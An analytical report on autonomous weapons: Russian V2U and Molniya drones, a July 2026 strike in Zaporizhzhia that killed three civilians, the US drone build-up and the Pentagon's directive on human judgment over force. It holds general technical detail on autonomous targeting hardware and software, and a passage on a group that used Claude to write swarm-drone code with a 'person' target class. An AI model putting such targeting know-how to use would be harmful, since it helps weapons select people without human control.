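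HUR published details of captured drones in June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes its judgement that the V2U's key feature is its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describe the main parts:

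- a camera, which serves for both navigation and finding targets;
- a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module that can run image-recognition software;
- stored photographs of the terrain, which the computer probably compares with the camera's view to work out where the drone is;
- a laser sensor that faces the ground and probably measures height;
- a single satellite-navigation receiver, which suggests that the designers expected jamming and did not rely on it;
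- a modem that connects to the mobile phone network with a Ukrainian SIM card.

The modem matters most for human control because an operator could use it to fly the V2U like an ordinary first-person-view drone and choose the target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had these modems, but that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications. Without a link, Russia could not supervise the attack and Ukraine had no control signal to jam. However, the Ukrainian site ITnews describes a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, which lets drones relay each other's signals, so Russia may be building versions with and without a link.

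According to CSIS, the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available object-detection program, and uses contrast, shape and motion, rather than object type, to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. This description is odd because developers normally train YOLOv5 to label each object by class. Calibre Defence points out that a drone could easily recognise an armoured vehicle, but could hardly identify a civilian car in military use unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in.

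The best-known V2U attack shows how hard it is to judge from the ground whether drones are acting autonomously. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, reported that seven V2Us had circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in its market place. CSIS says the drones left a preplanned route after detecting the crowd, and treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. But a witness who saw them circle and dive could not have known whether this was part of the planned route. V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator might have directed at least one of them.

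### How many there are, and the spread to Molniya and Geran

Reliable production figures for the V2U are hard to find. In May 2025 Beskrestnov counted 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month if Russia kept up that pace. Russia would need fewer drones than flights, because a reconnaissance version lands by parachute and can fly again. Russia was still using the V2U in April 2026, when a Ukrainian unit shot one down, according to Charter 97's *Украинцы сбили российский БПЛА V2U с искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

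Russia has since put similar technology on the Molniya, a much cheaper drone made of plywood and foam. CSIS puts its initial cost at about $300 and reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. The ordinary Molniya has only terminal guidance, and its software follows whatever stands out by contrast and movement, without classifying it. The autonomous version has a Jetson computer and no control antenna. Jetsons start at $249, so adding one could nearly double the cost of the basic drone, but it would still be far cheaper than Russia's Lancet loitering munition, which costs around $50,000. The ordinary Molniya is not quite a software-convertible drone, because it probably needs a new computer as well as new software, but the conversion looks easy for a factory.

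*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia had begun deploying the autonomous version of its Molniya drone in large numbers. "Mass use" may be an overstatement, because *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) puts Molniya launches of all kinds towards Zaporizhzhia at up to ten a day, and the autonomous share is unknown.

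The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, is a larger one-way attack drone that can reach cities far behind the front. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that HUR found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin in a Geran shot down in June 2025. This hardware could support autonomous target selection, but its presence does not show that Russia uses it that way. The seeker that Salon describes on some Gerans provides only terminal guidance. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, Beskrestnov predicts that Russia will move the V2U's system from the Molniya to the Shahed family. If it does, drones that choose their own targets could search cities that have so far been beyond their range.

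### The strike of 6 July 2026

The New York Times published an investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike on 24 August 2026, based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) summarise its findings, which suggest this sequence:

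1. Russian operators programmed a Molniya to fly to a petrol station about 14 kilometres from the front.
2. It flew in with about five others, none of them transmitting radio signals.
3. Near the station, its software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise.
4. It failed to get around an apartment building and crashed into a wall.
5. It exploded near people who were sheltering there.

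The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The strike was part of a longer campaign. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May, mainly against petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. The acting mayor said Russian drones had hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. The total does not show how many of those drones chose their own targets. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can correct them. A drone without a link cannot send back a record of its errors, so Russia would have to watch the attacks from other aircraft or rely on reports from the ground.

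The evidence is much stronger than for the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the Jetson inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed module was its product, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, and says it does not sell the modules in Russia. But Meduza says the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The only account of what that drone's computer contained comes from Ukrainian officials, who said the module was unencrypted and that specialists had read its terrain images and targeting code.

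Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Some reports state this without qualification, but Rzeczpospolita makes it conditional on the findings being confirmed. CSIS's own paper says that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, which seems to conflict with Bondar's claim unless those casualties were only injuries.

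### What did the software choose?

Hindustan Times reports that the operators gave the drone a place to search but no particular target, and that its software looked there for a type of object it had learned to recognise, which would mean the software chose the target. Salon reports that people selected the petrol station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point, which it calls a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting". The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators directed the drone to a specific station.

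The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over whether the station was the target or only the area to search for one. Under the American definition, the drone could count as semi-autonomous if the station was the target, because an operator had selected it. Choosing a propane tank within the station would then be like choosing the weakest part of a tank's armour, which CSIS says the Lancet can reportedly do. If the station only marked a search area, the drone selected the target itself and was autonomous under that definition.

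One way to judge whether the drone was semi-autonomous is to ask whether it would have attacked a propane tank its camera picked up behind a house on the way. If so, people had chosen only a type of object and a rough location. If its code allowed an attack only within the station's boundaries, the case for calling it semi-autonomous is much stronger. The published findings do not settle this, but specialists who can read the code might be able to.

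Whether people picked the petrol station matters less under the ICRC's definition. The drone used force when its camera's view matched a stored profile, and the operators did not know exactly which object it would hit or when. Sending it to a known station greatly reduced that uncertainty but did not remove it, so the drone probably counts as autonomous under this definition either way.

On either reading, the three people died because the drone hit a building on its way to something else, not because the software chose them. Piloted drones and missiles flying to fixed coordinates can also hit buildings by accident. The deaths are better evidence of poor navigation, and of the danger of having nobody who can turn a drone away, than of a mistake in recognising targets.

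### Who is responsible?

If people chose the petrol station as the target, responsibility is fairly easy to assign. A petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object, and the laws of war forbid attacking it unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. Even then, the attacker must take precautions to spare people nearby. Whoever ordered the strike made the decision that most needs justifying, and it matters little which part of the station the software selected.

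Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who doubts that prosecutors could prove a commander's intent in such cases, writes that the operators here "selected a target category, not a victim". If they had sent the drone to hunt armoured vehicles and it had mistaken a bus for one, that would leave a serious gap in responsibility.

The gap is narrower in Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks at petrol stations are mostly civilian objects. Someone decided to train the software on them, and someone, perhaps the same person, decided to send it into a city of civilians. Both decisions came before launch and could leave records. It could still be difficult to prove that a commander knew what the software would attack, especially if the developers and crew belonged to different organisations. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments cited by Euromaidan Press identify Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main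 operator of the autonomous Molniya, but not who chose its target classes.

### What can prove that a machine chose

Investigators have several kinds of evidence, and most of them have another possible explanation.

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signal | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A flight to preset coordinates, or control through a fibre-optic cable |
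| A camera and an AI computer | The drone could recognise objects | Software that only navigates |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by camera | A camera-guided flight to preset coordinates |
| Targeting code and trained classes | The drone could attack certain types of object | An attack in which the software never found a match |
| A flight log | What the software detected and when it attacked | A damaged or altered record |

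A drone flying to preset coordinates could still need a Jetson computer for navigation. DroneXL argues that it would have no use for one, but the same article describes the V2U's Jetson comparing camera images with stored terrain to navigate through jamming. A missing radio is also weaker evidence than it was that a drone has no operator, since Beskrestnov says Russia is testing a Molniya controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Investigators would need to check for a cable as well as an antenna.

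The code is much better evidence, but it proves only what the hardware could do. DroneXL goes further and calls it proof of what the hardware was doing. The drone may have hit the apartment building before a propane tank came into its camera's view, in which case the software had not yet chosen a target. Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone began descending steeply towards the station before it hit the wall, which suggests that an attack had begun, but a drone diving at preset coordinates could look the same. A log of what the software detected in the last seconds of the flight would show whether it had chosen a target, but Meduza's list of the evidence does not include one.

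The code recovered in Zaporizhzhia provides evidence that is missing for Libya. The UN panel's 2021 report described the programming of the Kargu-2 drones in Libya but did not establish that any of them had attacked without an operator. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 and choose its targets, so finding one on a battlefield does not reveal how it attacked. The panel's passage gives no target classes or flight log to settle the question. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas suggest that no pilot was controlling the drone, and the code reportedly shows what it would look for. Together they make autonomous target selection likely, though not certain.

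Investigators may not get such good evidence again. Beskrestnov says that an autonomous Molniya shot down in July had a separate circuit to blow up the drone if anyone opened its top cover. Russia could also encrypt the computers, which would leave investigators with a camera and a chip whose purpose they would have to guess.

Evidence sometimes turns up before a weapon is built. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group, probably Russian freelancers, who used the company's AI model Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The drones' onboard model could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation without human involvement. The group trained its image software on Ukrainian combat footage and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic banned the accounts and judged that the group was not a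 state body. The company's records show the developers' intentions much more clearly than wreckage would, but they do not show that any such drone flew in combat.

### No recall and no abort

A crew cannot control a drone without a radio link after launching it. Charter 97 reports that the V2U flies at 60 to 100 kilometres an hour for up to two hours. It would therefore take 8 to 14 minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front to the petrol station. In that time, people could walk into the target area or a commander could learn that the target was a mistake, and the crew could not stop the attack.

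The drones fly for only two hours, whereas a sea mine can wait for years, so an order to cease fire would fail to reach only the drones already in the air. The more serious problem is that several drones can repeat the same error. When Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders could stop the next shot. If six drones with the same faulty software are launched together, the crew cannot stop the other five after the first one crashes.

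Removing the link makes the drone safer in one way, because an enemy cannot take it over by radio in flight. But it does not protect against a false order or a mistaken launch, and it removes the chance to correct one. Safeguards against an unwanted release therefore have to work before launch. After that, only software limits remain, such as a boundary, a timer or an instruction to ditch if the drone finds no match. The Ukrainian findings published so far do not show whether the Molniya has any of these.

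Russia's own idea of human control includes being able to deactivate a weapon. Operators cannot deactivate a drone with no receiver after launch, although limits on its target types could still apply. Only the defenders can stop it. In early July, Ukrainian crews brought down an autonomous Molniya over Zaporizhzhia for the first time. They used interceptor drones because there was no signal to jam.

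## The American build-up of armed drones

The United States has spent the past three years trying to buy armed drones in large numbers, while Russia has removed the radio link from some of its drones. Under its first programme, in 2023, the United States promised thousands, and in June 2026 the Pentagon was aiming for more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Orders have grown much faster than deliveries, and it is not publicly known how much some of the weapons can do without human involvement.

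### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) put the cost at about $1 billion and say Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. A former official later said that only hundreds of systems had reached the forces by June 2025, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman do not know whether Replicator met its August 2025 deadline.

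Not all of these systems were weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists the Altius-600 and the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, but also the Ghost-X, which is mainly a reconnaissance drone, and reportedly an uncrewed submarine. The Pentagon kept most of the list secret.

By September 2025 Replicator had passed to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which works on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. Drone Dominance, a separate programme launched that December, buys small first-person-view drones through a series of four competitions. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 handles defences against drones.

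In a July 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put nearly all of this build-up under a single portfolio manager, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the manager is not responsible for the largest weapons programmes or the Navy's medium-sized drone ships.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to start work by 1 October 2027. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress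 as weak. The internal Pentagon memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces and "deliver persistent combat power". This does not specify whether its commander could order an attack or would only supply weapons to other commanders.

### The $54 billion request

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, compared with $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This roughly 240-fold increase exaggerates the growth in spending on uncrewed systems. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and that DAWG could spend it over five years. Spread evenly, that is nearly $11 billion a year. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had already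 invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems over the past year, so annual spending might not double.

Congress has not agreed to the request. The ordinary budget contained $1 billion of it, and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

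Neither bill had become law by early December, and Defense Daily reported that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, had called reconciliation "not an option" in June. The build-up would not necessarily stop if reconciliation failed. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026).

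### Orders and deliveries

Drone Dominance already has its funding of about $1.1 billion. Its manager, Travis Metz, described the first competition in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). About 100 service members at Fort Benning in Georgia tried to hit targets up to 10 kilometres away with drones from 25 companies, after two hours' training on each type. The winners shared an order for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, for delivery within five months.

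Deliveries were slow. By June the companies had shipped a first batch and nearly 2,000 more, dpa-AFX reported. By mid-August only three of the 11 winning companies had finished delivering, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) attributes the delays to a lack of parts. China makes more than 90% of the world's non-military small drones, and the Pentagon is phasing Chinese parts out of its own drones, starting with batteries and motors.

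The second competition, in August, added night attacks, jamming and targets 15 kilometres away. The Pentagon planned to order 60,000 drones from the winners, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports orders for 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy. Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* values the round at $300 million, which is still $5,000 per drone. The Pentagon's target is about $3,000, and Metz hoped for less than $2,000.

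The table separates what the Pentagon has asked for from what it has received and used.

| Stage | Programme and date | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Breaking Defense |
| Funded | DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Breaking Defense |
| Funded | Drone Dominance, two years | $1.1 billion | dpa-AFX |
| Ordered | Small drones, first round | 30,000 | Senate Armed Services Committee |
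| Ordered | Small drones, second round | 22,000 from two companies, of 60,000 planned | Military Times and ExecutiveGov |
| Delivered | Replicator, by June 2025 | hundreds | Hicks and Sherman |
| Delivered | Small drones, by June 2026 | a first batch and nearly 2,000 more | dpa-AFX |
| Delivered | Middle East, 2026 | over 1,300 attack drones, over 100 vessels, over 24,000 counter-drone systems | ExecutiveGov |
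| Used | One-way attack drones against Iran, by 5 March 2026 | hundreds | Senate Armed Services Committee |

Subtracting the last row from the one above does not give the remaining stock, because some of the drones used in early March may have arrived before 2026 and the usage figure covers only the first days of the war.

### What each type can do without a person

The small drones are the best documented. Neros advertises that its Archer AI can "fly itself to an operator-selected target", which is terminal guidance of the kind Ukraine uses. Metz said that some entrants in the first competition had automated target recognition for the last 100 metres, which takes less than four seconds to fly at 100 kilometres an hour. Perennial advertises "precise, autonomous engagement", which could mean terminal guidance or much greater autonomy.

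Metz told the senators that operators are "on the loop" 100% of the time. They can be only while the link to the drone works, and Neros sells its guidance for places where jamming cuts communications. The programme also plans to add autonomy with each round, so that the drones need less piloting by 2027.

Much less is public about the larger attack drones. The main one is LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, which American forces first used in combat against Iran in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly said at the hearing that LUCAS had shown it could resist jamming autonomously, and that he believed it had some ability to swarm. When Kelly asked whether AI was helping to choose targets, Major General Steven Marks, the director of DAWG, would answer only in a classified briefing. It remained unclear after the hearing whether LUCAS flies to fixed coordinates or looks for its own targets.

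The Altius, whose maker says that an operator still makes the final call, falls between the two.

The vessels sent to the Middle East carry out reconnaissance and strikes. A boat that can steer itself around other ships does not necessarily choose its own targets. Marks declined to discuss underwater systems in public. The published total of 24,000 counter-drone systems does not separate interceptors from jammers and sensors. The reason for letting Patriot fire automatically also applies to the interceptors. An interceptor fired by mistake over open desert would usually destroy a drone, but near an airfield it could destroy an aircraft and kill its crew.

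### One operator and many weapons

An army with 200,000 piloted drones would have the crews to fly only a fraction of them at once. Replicator's second set of purchases, announced in November 2024, therefore put money into software that lets different drones and boats work together. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon chose seven companies for this. Such software generally works as follows:

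1. Each weapon reports its position, fuel and sensor readings in a common format, whoever made it.
2. The operator marks an area on a map and sets a task, such as finding missile launchers.
3. The software divides the task among the weapons and reassigns the work if one is lost.
4. When a weapon finds a possible target, the software shows it to the operator.
5. The operator approves the attack or, under a looser rule, has a short time to stop it.

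The first four steps save a great deal of labour, but the fifth gets no quicker as the number of weapons grows. If *N* drones find targets at about the same time and the operator has *T* seconds before the attacks must go ahead or fail, the operator can give each attack *T*/*N* seconds of attention. If *T* is a minute, that is 12 seconds each for five drones, three seconds for 20, and just over half a second for 100. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute for a single target.

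In practice an operator would probably not divide the time so evenly. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can make three in a minute, however many drones there are. When 20 drones each have an attack to check in that minute, 17 attacks go unchecked. If a person must approve each attack ("in the loop"), those 17 drones wait and may lose their targets. If attacks go ahead unless someone objects ("on the loop"), all 17 go ahead. The difference between the two rules hardly matters when an attentive operator supervises only one drone.

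Commanders could send the drones a minute apart to give an operator a full minute to review each attack, but a mass attack works because the drones arrive together, before the defenders can reload. Commanders could also add operators, which gives up some of the labour saved, or let one operator approve a whole group of targets. Group approval is reasonable for a column of tanks in the desert, but much less so for vehicles scattered through a town.

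Senator Jack Reed raised this problem at the March hearing, saying that large numbers of autonomous systems increase the chance of miscalculation. Reed had 28 seconds left for an answer, and Metz said the topic needed 28 hours.

### Accidents in testing

Drone boats have had some of the most serious accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had then hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The captain survived. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failures and human error.

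The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running Lattice, Anduril's command software, had rejected their instructions and shut down during another Navy exercise that year. The newspaper also reported that an Anduril interceptor had started a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon, and that Ukrainian troops had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it crashed or missed its targets. Anduril responded that it tests constantly and expects to fail often.

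That is a fair defence of testing, and none of these accidents involved a weapon attacking someone by mistake. A boat that shuts down when it cannot interpret an order is also behaving safely, although other ships might run into it. But many boats failed together because they shared software, and a fault that made weapons act instead of stop could also affect many at once. The boat under tow is more worrying when considering the risk of release without orders, because it moved when the people beside it did not expect it to.

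### The case for mass

Hicks said that Replicator would help the United States overcome China's advantage of "more ships, more missiles, more forces". If China invaded Taiwan, thousands of cheap drones would be harder to destroy than a few large ships, and the invasion fleet would have to defend itself against all of them. American officials hope that Chinese leaders would expect heavy losses and not attack.

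Cost per shot is the other half of the argument. A defender who fires a missile worth millions of dollars at a drone worth thousands spends far more than the attacker, even when the missile hits. The United States has been in this position. According to Defense Daily, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that American forces have lost between half and two-thirds of their missile interceptors since June 2025.

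The cost of a hit depends on a drone's success rate as well as its price. If 15% of $5,000 drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $33,000. If terminal guidance raises the rate to 75%, as CSIS's figures for Ukraine suggest it might, each hit costs less than $7,000. Guidance would then save more per hit than halving the drone's price, so even a buyer with no interest in autonomy for its own sake has a strong reason to pay for it.

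The argument is weaker for the small drones that make up most of the orders. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but the competitions tested strikes at 10 and 15 kilometres. Metz acknowledged that distance rules these drones out for many missions in the Pacific. They could still help if they were on Taiwan before an invasion, or if ships or larger aircraft carried them close. Larger drones and boats suit the plan better, but the United States has far fewer of them, and the Congressional Research Service notes doubts about their range and performance in bad weather.

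Secrecy also works against deterrence. Hicks and Sherman recall Chinese commentary that dismissed Replicator as "impossible to achieve". A half-hour programme on Chinese state television in 2024 showed that Replicator had attracted attention, but Chinese planners may not fear weapons whose numbers and abilities the Pentagon will not reveal.

### How long a stock stays useful

Senator Mazie Hirono asked at the hearing where 300,000 drones would be stored and whether they would become obsolete. Metz said units would use most of them in training within months. Proper training could use up hundreds of thousands a year. The number of drones in storage may therefore stay well below the number bought, so a goal of "fielding" 200,000 is a poor guide to the size of a future stockpile.

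Drones stockpiled for a war would quickly become less effective, because batteries degrade and enemies learn to jam radios. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that Ukrainian manufacturers revise their drones every two weeks, while Drone Dominance holds a competition every six months. If the Pentagon wanted to keep 200,000 drones no more than six months old, it would have to buy 400,000 a year. At the target price of $3,000 each, that would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than the whole two-year programme costs.

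Keeping factories ready would be cheaper than filling warehouses, and the Pentagon plans to use some of the DAWG money to keep production lines active after the first large purchases. But a shortage of parts held up an order for 30,000 drones even while the companies could still buy many components from China. They could not count on Chinese components in a war over Taiwan, so some stockpiling of drones, or at least of motors and batteries, seems unavoidable.

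New software can keep an older drone useful for longer. Metz said that developers may retrain the models on board every week or even every night. The version that soldiers tried at Fort Benning could then be dozens of updates old by the time the drone is used in combat. Without a new test, there would be little evidence of what the latest version recognises as a target, even if the Fort Benning trial went well.

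## US rules on who may authorise an autonomous attack

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), mainly determines who must approve a type of weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they field it. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The first version dates from 2012. American drones must comply with the directive even if developers retrain their software every week.

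In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Officials were reportedly still revising it in late September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to the rules.

### Approving a weapon, a mission or an attack

Approval can mean permission to field a type of weapon, to send it on a mission or to carry out a particular attack. The table uses an imaginary drone that hunts for radars as an example.

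| What someone approves | Example | Who decides | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon type | The Army may field the drone | Three senior Pentagon officials | Two reviews, with tests and a legal review |
| A mission | Twenty drones may search a valley for an hour | A commander | Use that fits the weapon's design, testing and approval, and obeys the law of war |
| An attack | One drone may dive on one radar | An operator, or nobody | No separate approval if the weapon is autonomous |

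Most of the directive concerns types of weapon. It requires commanders to follow the rules of engagement on each mission, but it does not specify how senior a commander must be to launch an attack. That is set in other orders, which can change quickly. After a Patriot battery killed an American pilot in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, and this change did not require a new review of the weapon.

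### What counts as human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that designers allow the people who command and operate a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), rejected any "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how the weapon is used.

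A commander can exercise judgment before the launch. Someone who sends radar-hunting drones into a valley after checking that it contains no civilian radar may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody will see the targets. Near a civilian airport, the same drones might need an operator who can approve or stop each attack. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that has to cover both missile defence and small drones, but it leaves the standard undefined, so violations are hard to prove.

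The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, though some officials have described it as if it did. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone weapons, said that under Pentagon policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this "simply wrong". In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

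The official may have meant current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it notes the Pentagon has never directly said so. If keeping a person in the loop is only a practice, the Pentagon could end it without changing the directive.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the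 weapon.

An approved weapon needs a new review if a later version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures it is likely to face. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this addition particularly consequential. He also points out that the new text covers any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if its crews usually operate it in another mode.

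The directive exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

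The last three may target only equipment, but equipment can have people inside it. The computer that launched missiles at Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 in 2003 was set to attack ballistic missiles, which are equipment. A new weapon that did the same job under supervision would not need senior review today.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. Before then, a supervised defensive weapon normally had to be near people who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The Pentagon can now put one on a drone boat with nobody aboard, where people can no longer supervise it if the link to the boat fails. Scharre notes that the exemption is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

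The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably covers far more of the drones the Pentagon is buying. A small drone with terminal guidance needs no senior review, because an operator picks the target. The exemption depends on how users intend to operate the weapon, not on everything its software can do. Users of the Altius drone reportedly choose to approve each attack. A strict reviewer could still require review of a drone like this because it has an autonomous mode, while a lenient one could accept the operating manual as proof that nobody intends to use that mode.

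Exempt weapons still go through ordinary safety and legal reviews, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortened for counter-drone weapons in September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials will issue interim approvals when tests show low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. Faster review is reasonable when drones are already attacking soldiers, but the ordinary reviews may be the only check on many of these types of weapon. The memo does not change the rules on when crews may fire.

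### Who can waive the review

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The 2012 version of the directive required the officials to ask together. Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause" from the whole approval process. As worded, the waiver removes the senior reviews but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review.

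The directive does not define "urgent", so nearly any new weapon could qualify for a waiver during a war, when a mistake in target selection would do the most harm. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver and, until 2029, report to it annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public knows very little about how the senior review process works. In 2019, seven years after the process began, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have rejected dangerous designs, approved everything or found that hardly any weapon needed a review.

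### Testing, time limits and lost links

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. After the initial operational test, further software changes must be tested to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, directs this work, so it could face a new version of some drones' software every week. Automated tests and simulations, which the directive encourages, could keep up with that pace, but they might miss changes the enemy had made since the last test. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

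The standard of proof also became looser in 2023. Testing previously had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can rule out every failure, but it lets officials decide how much confidence is enough.

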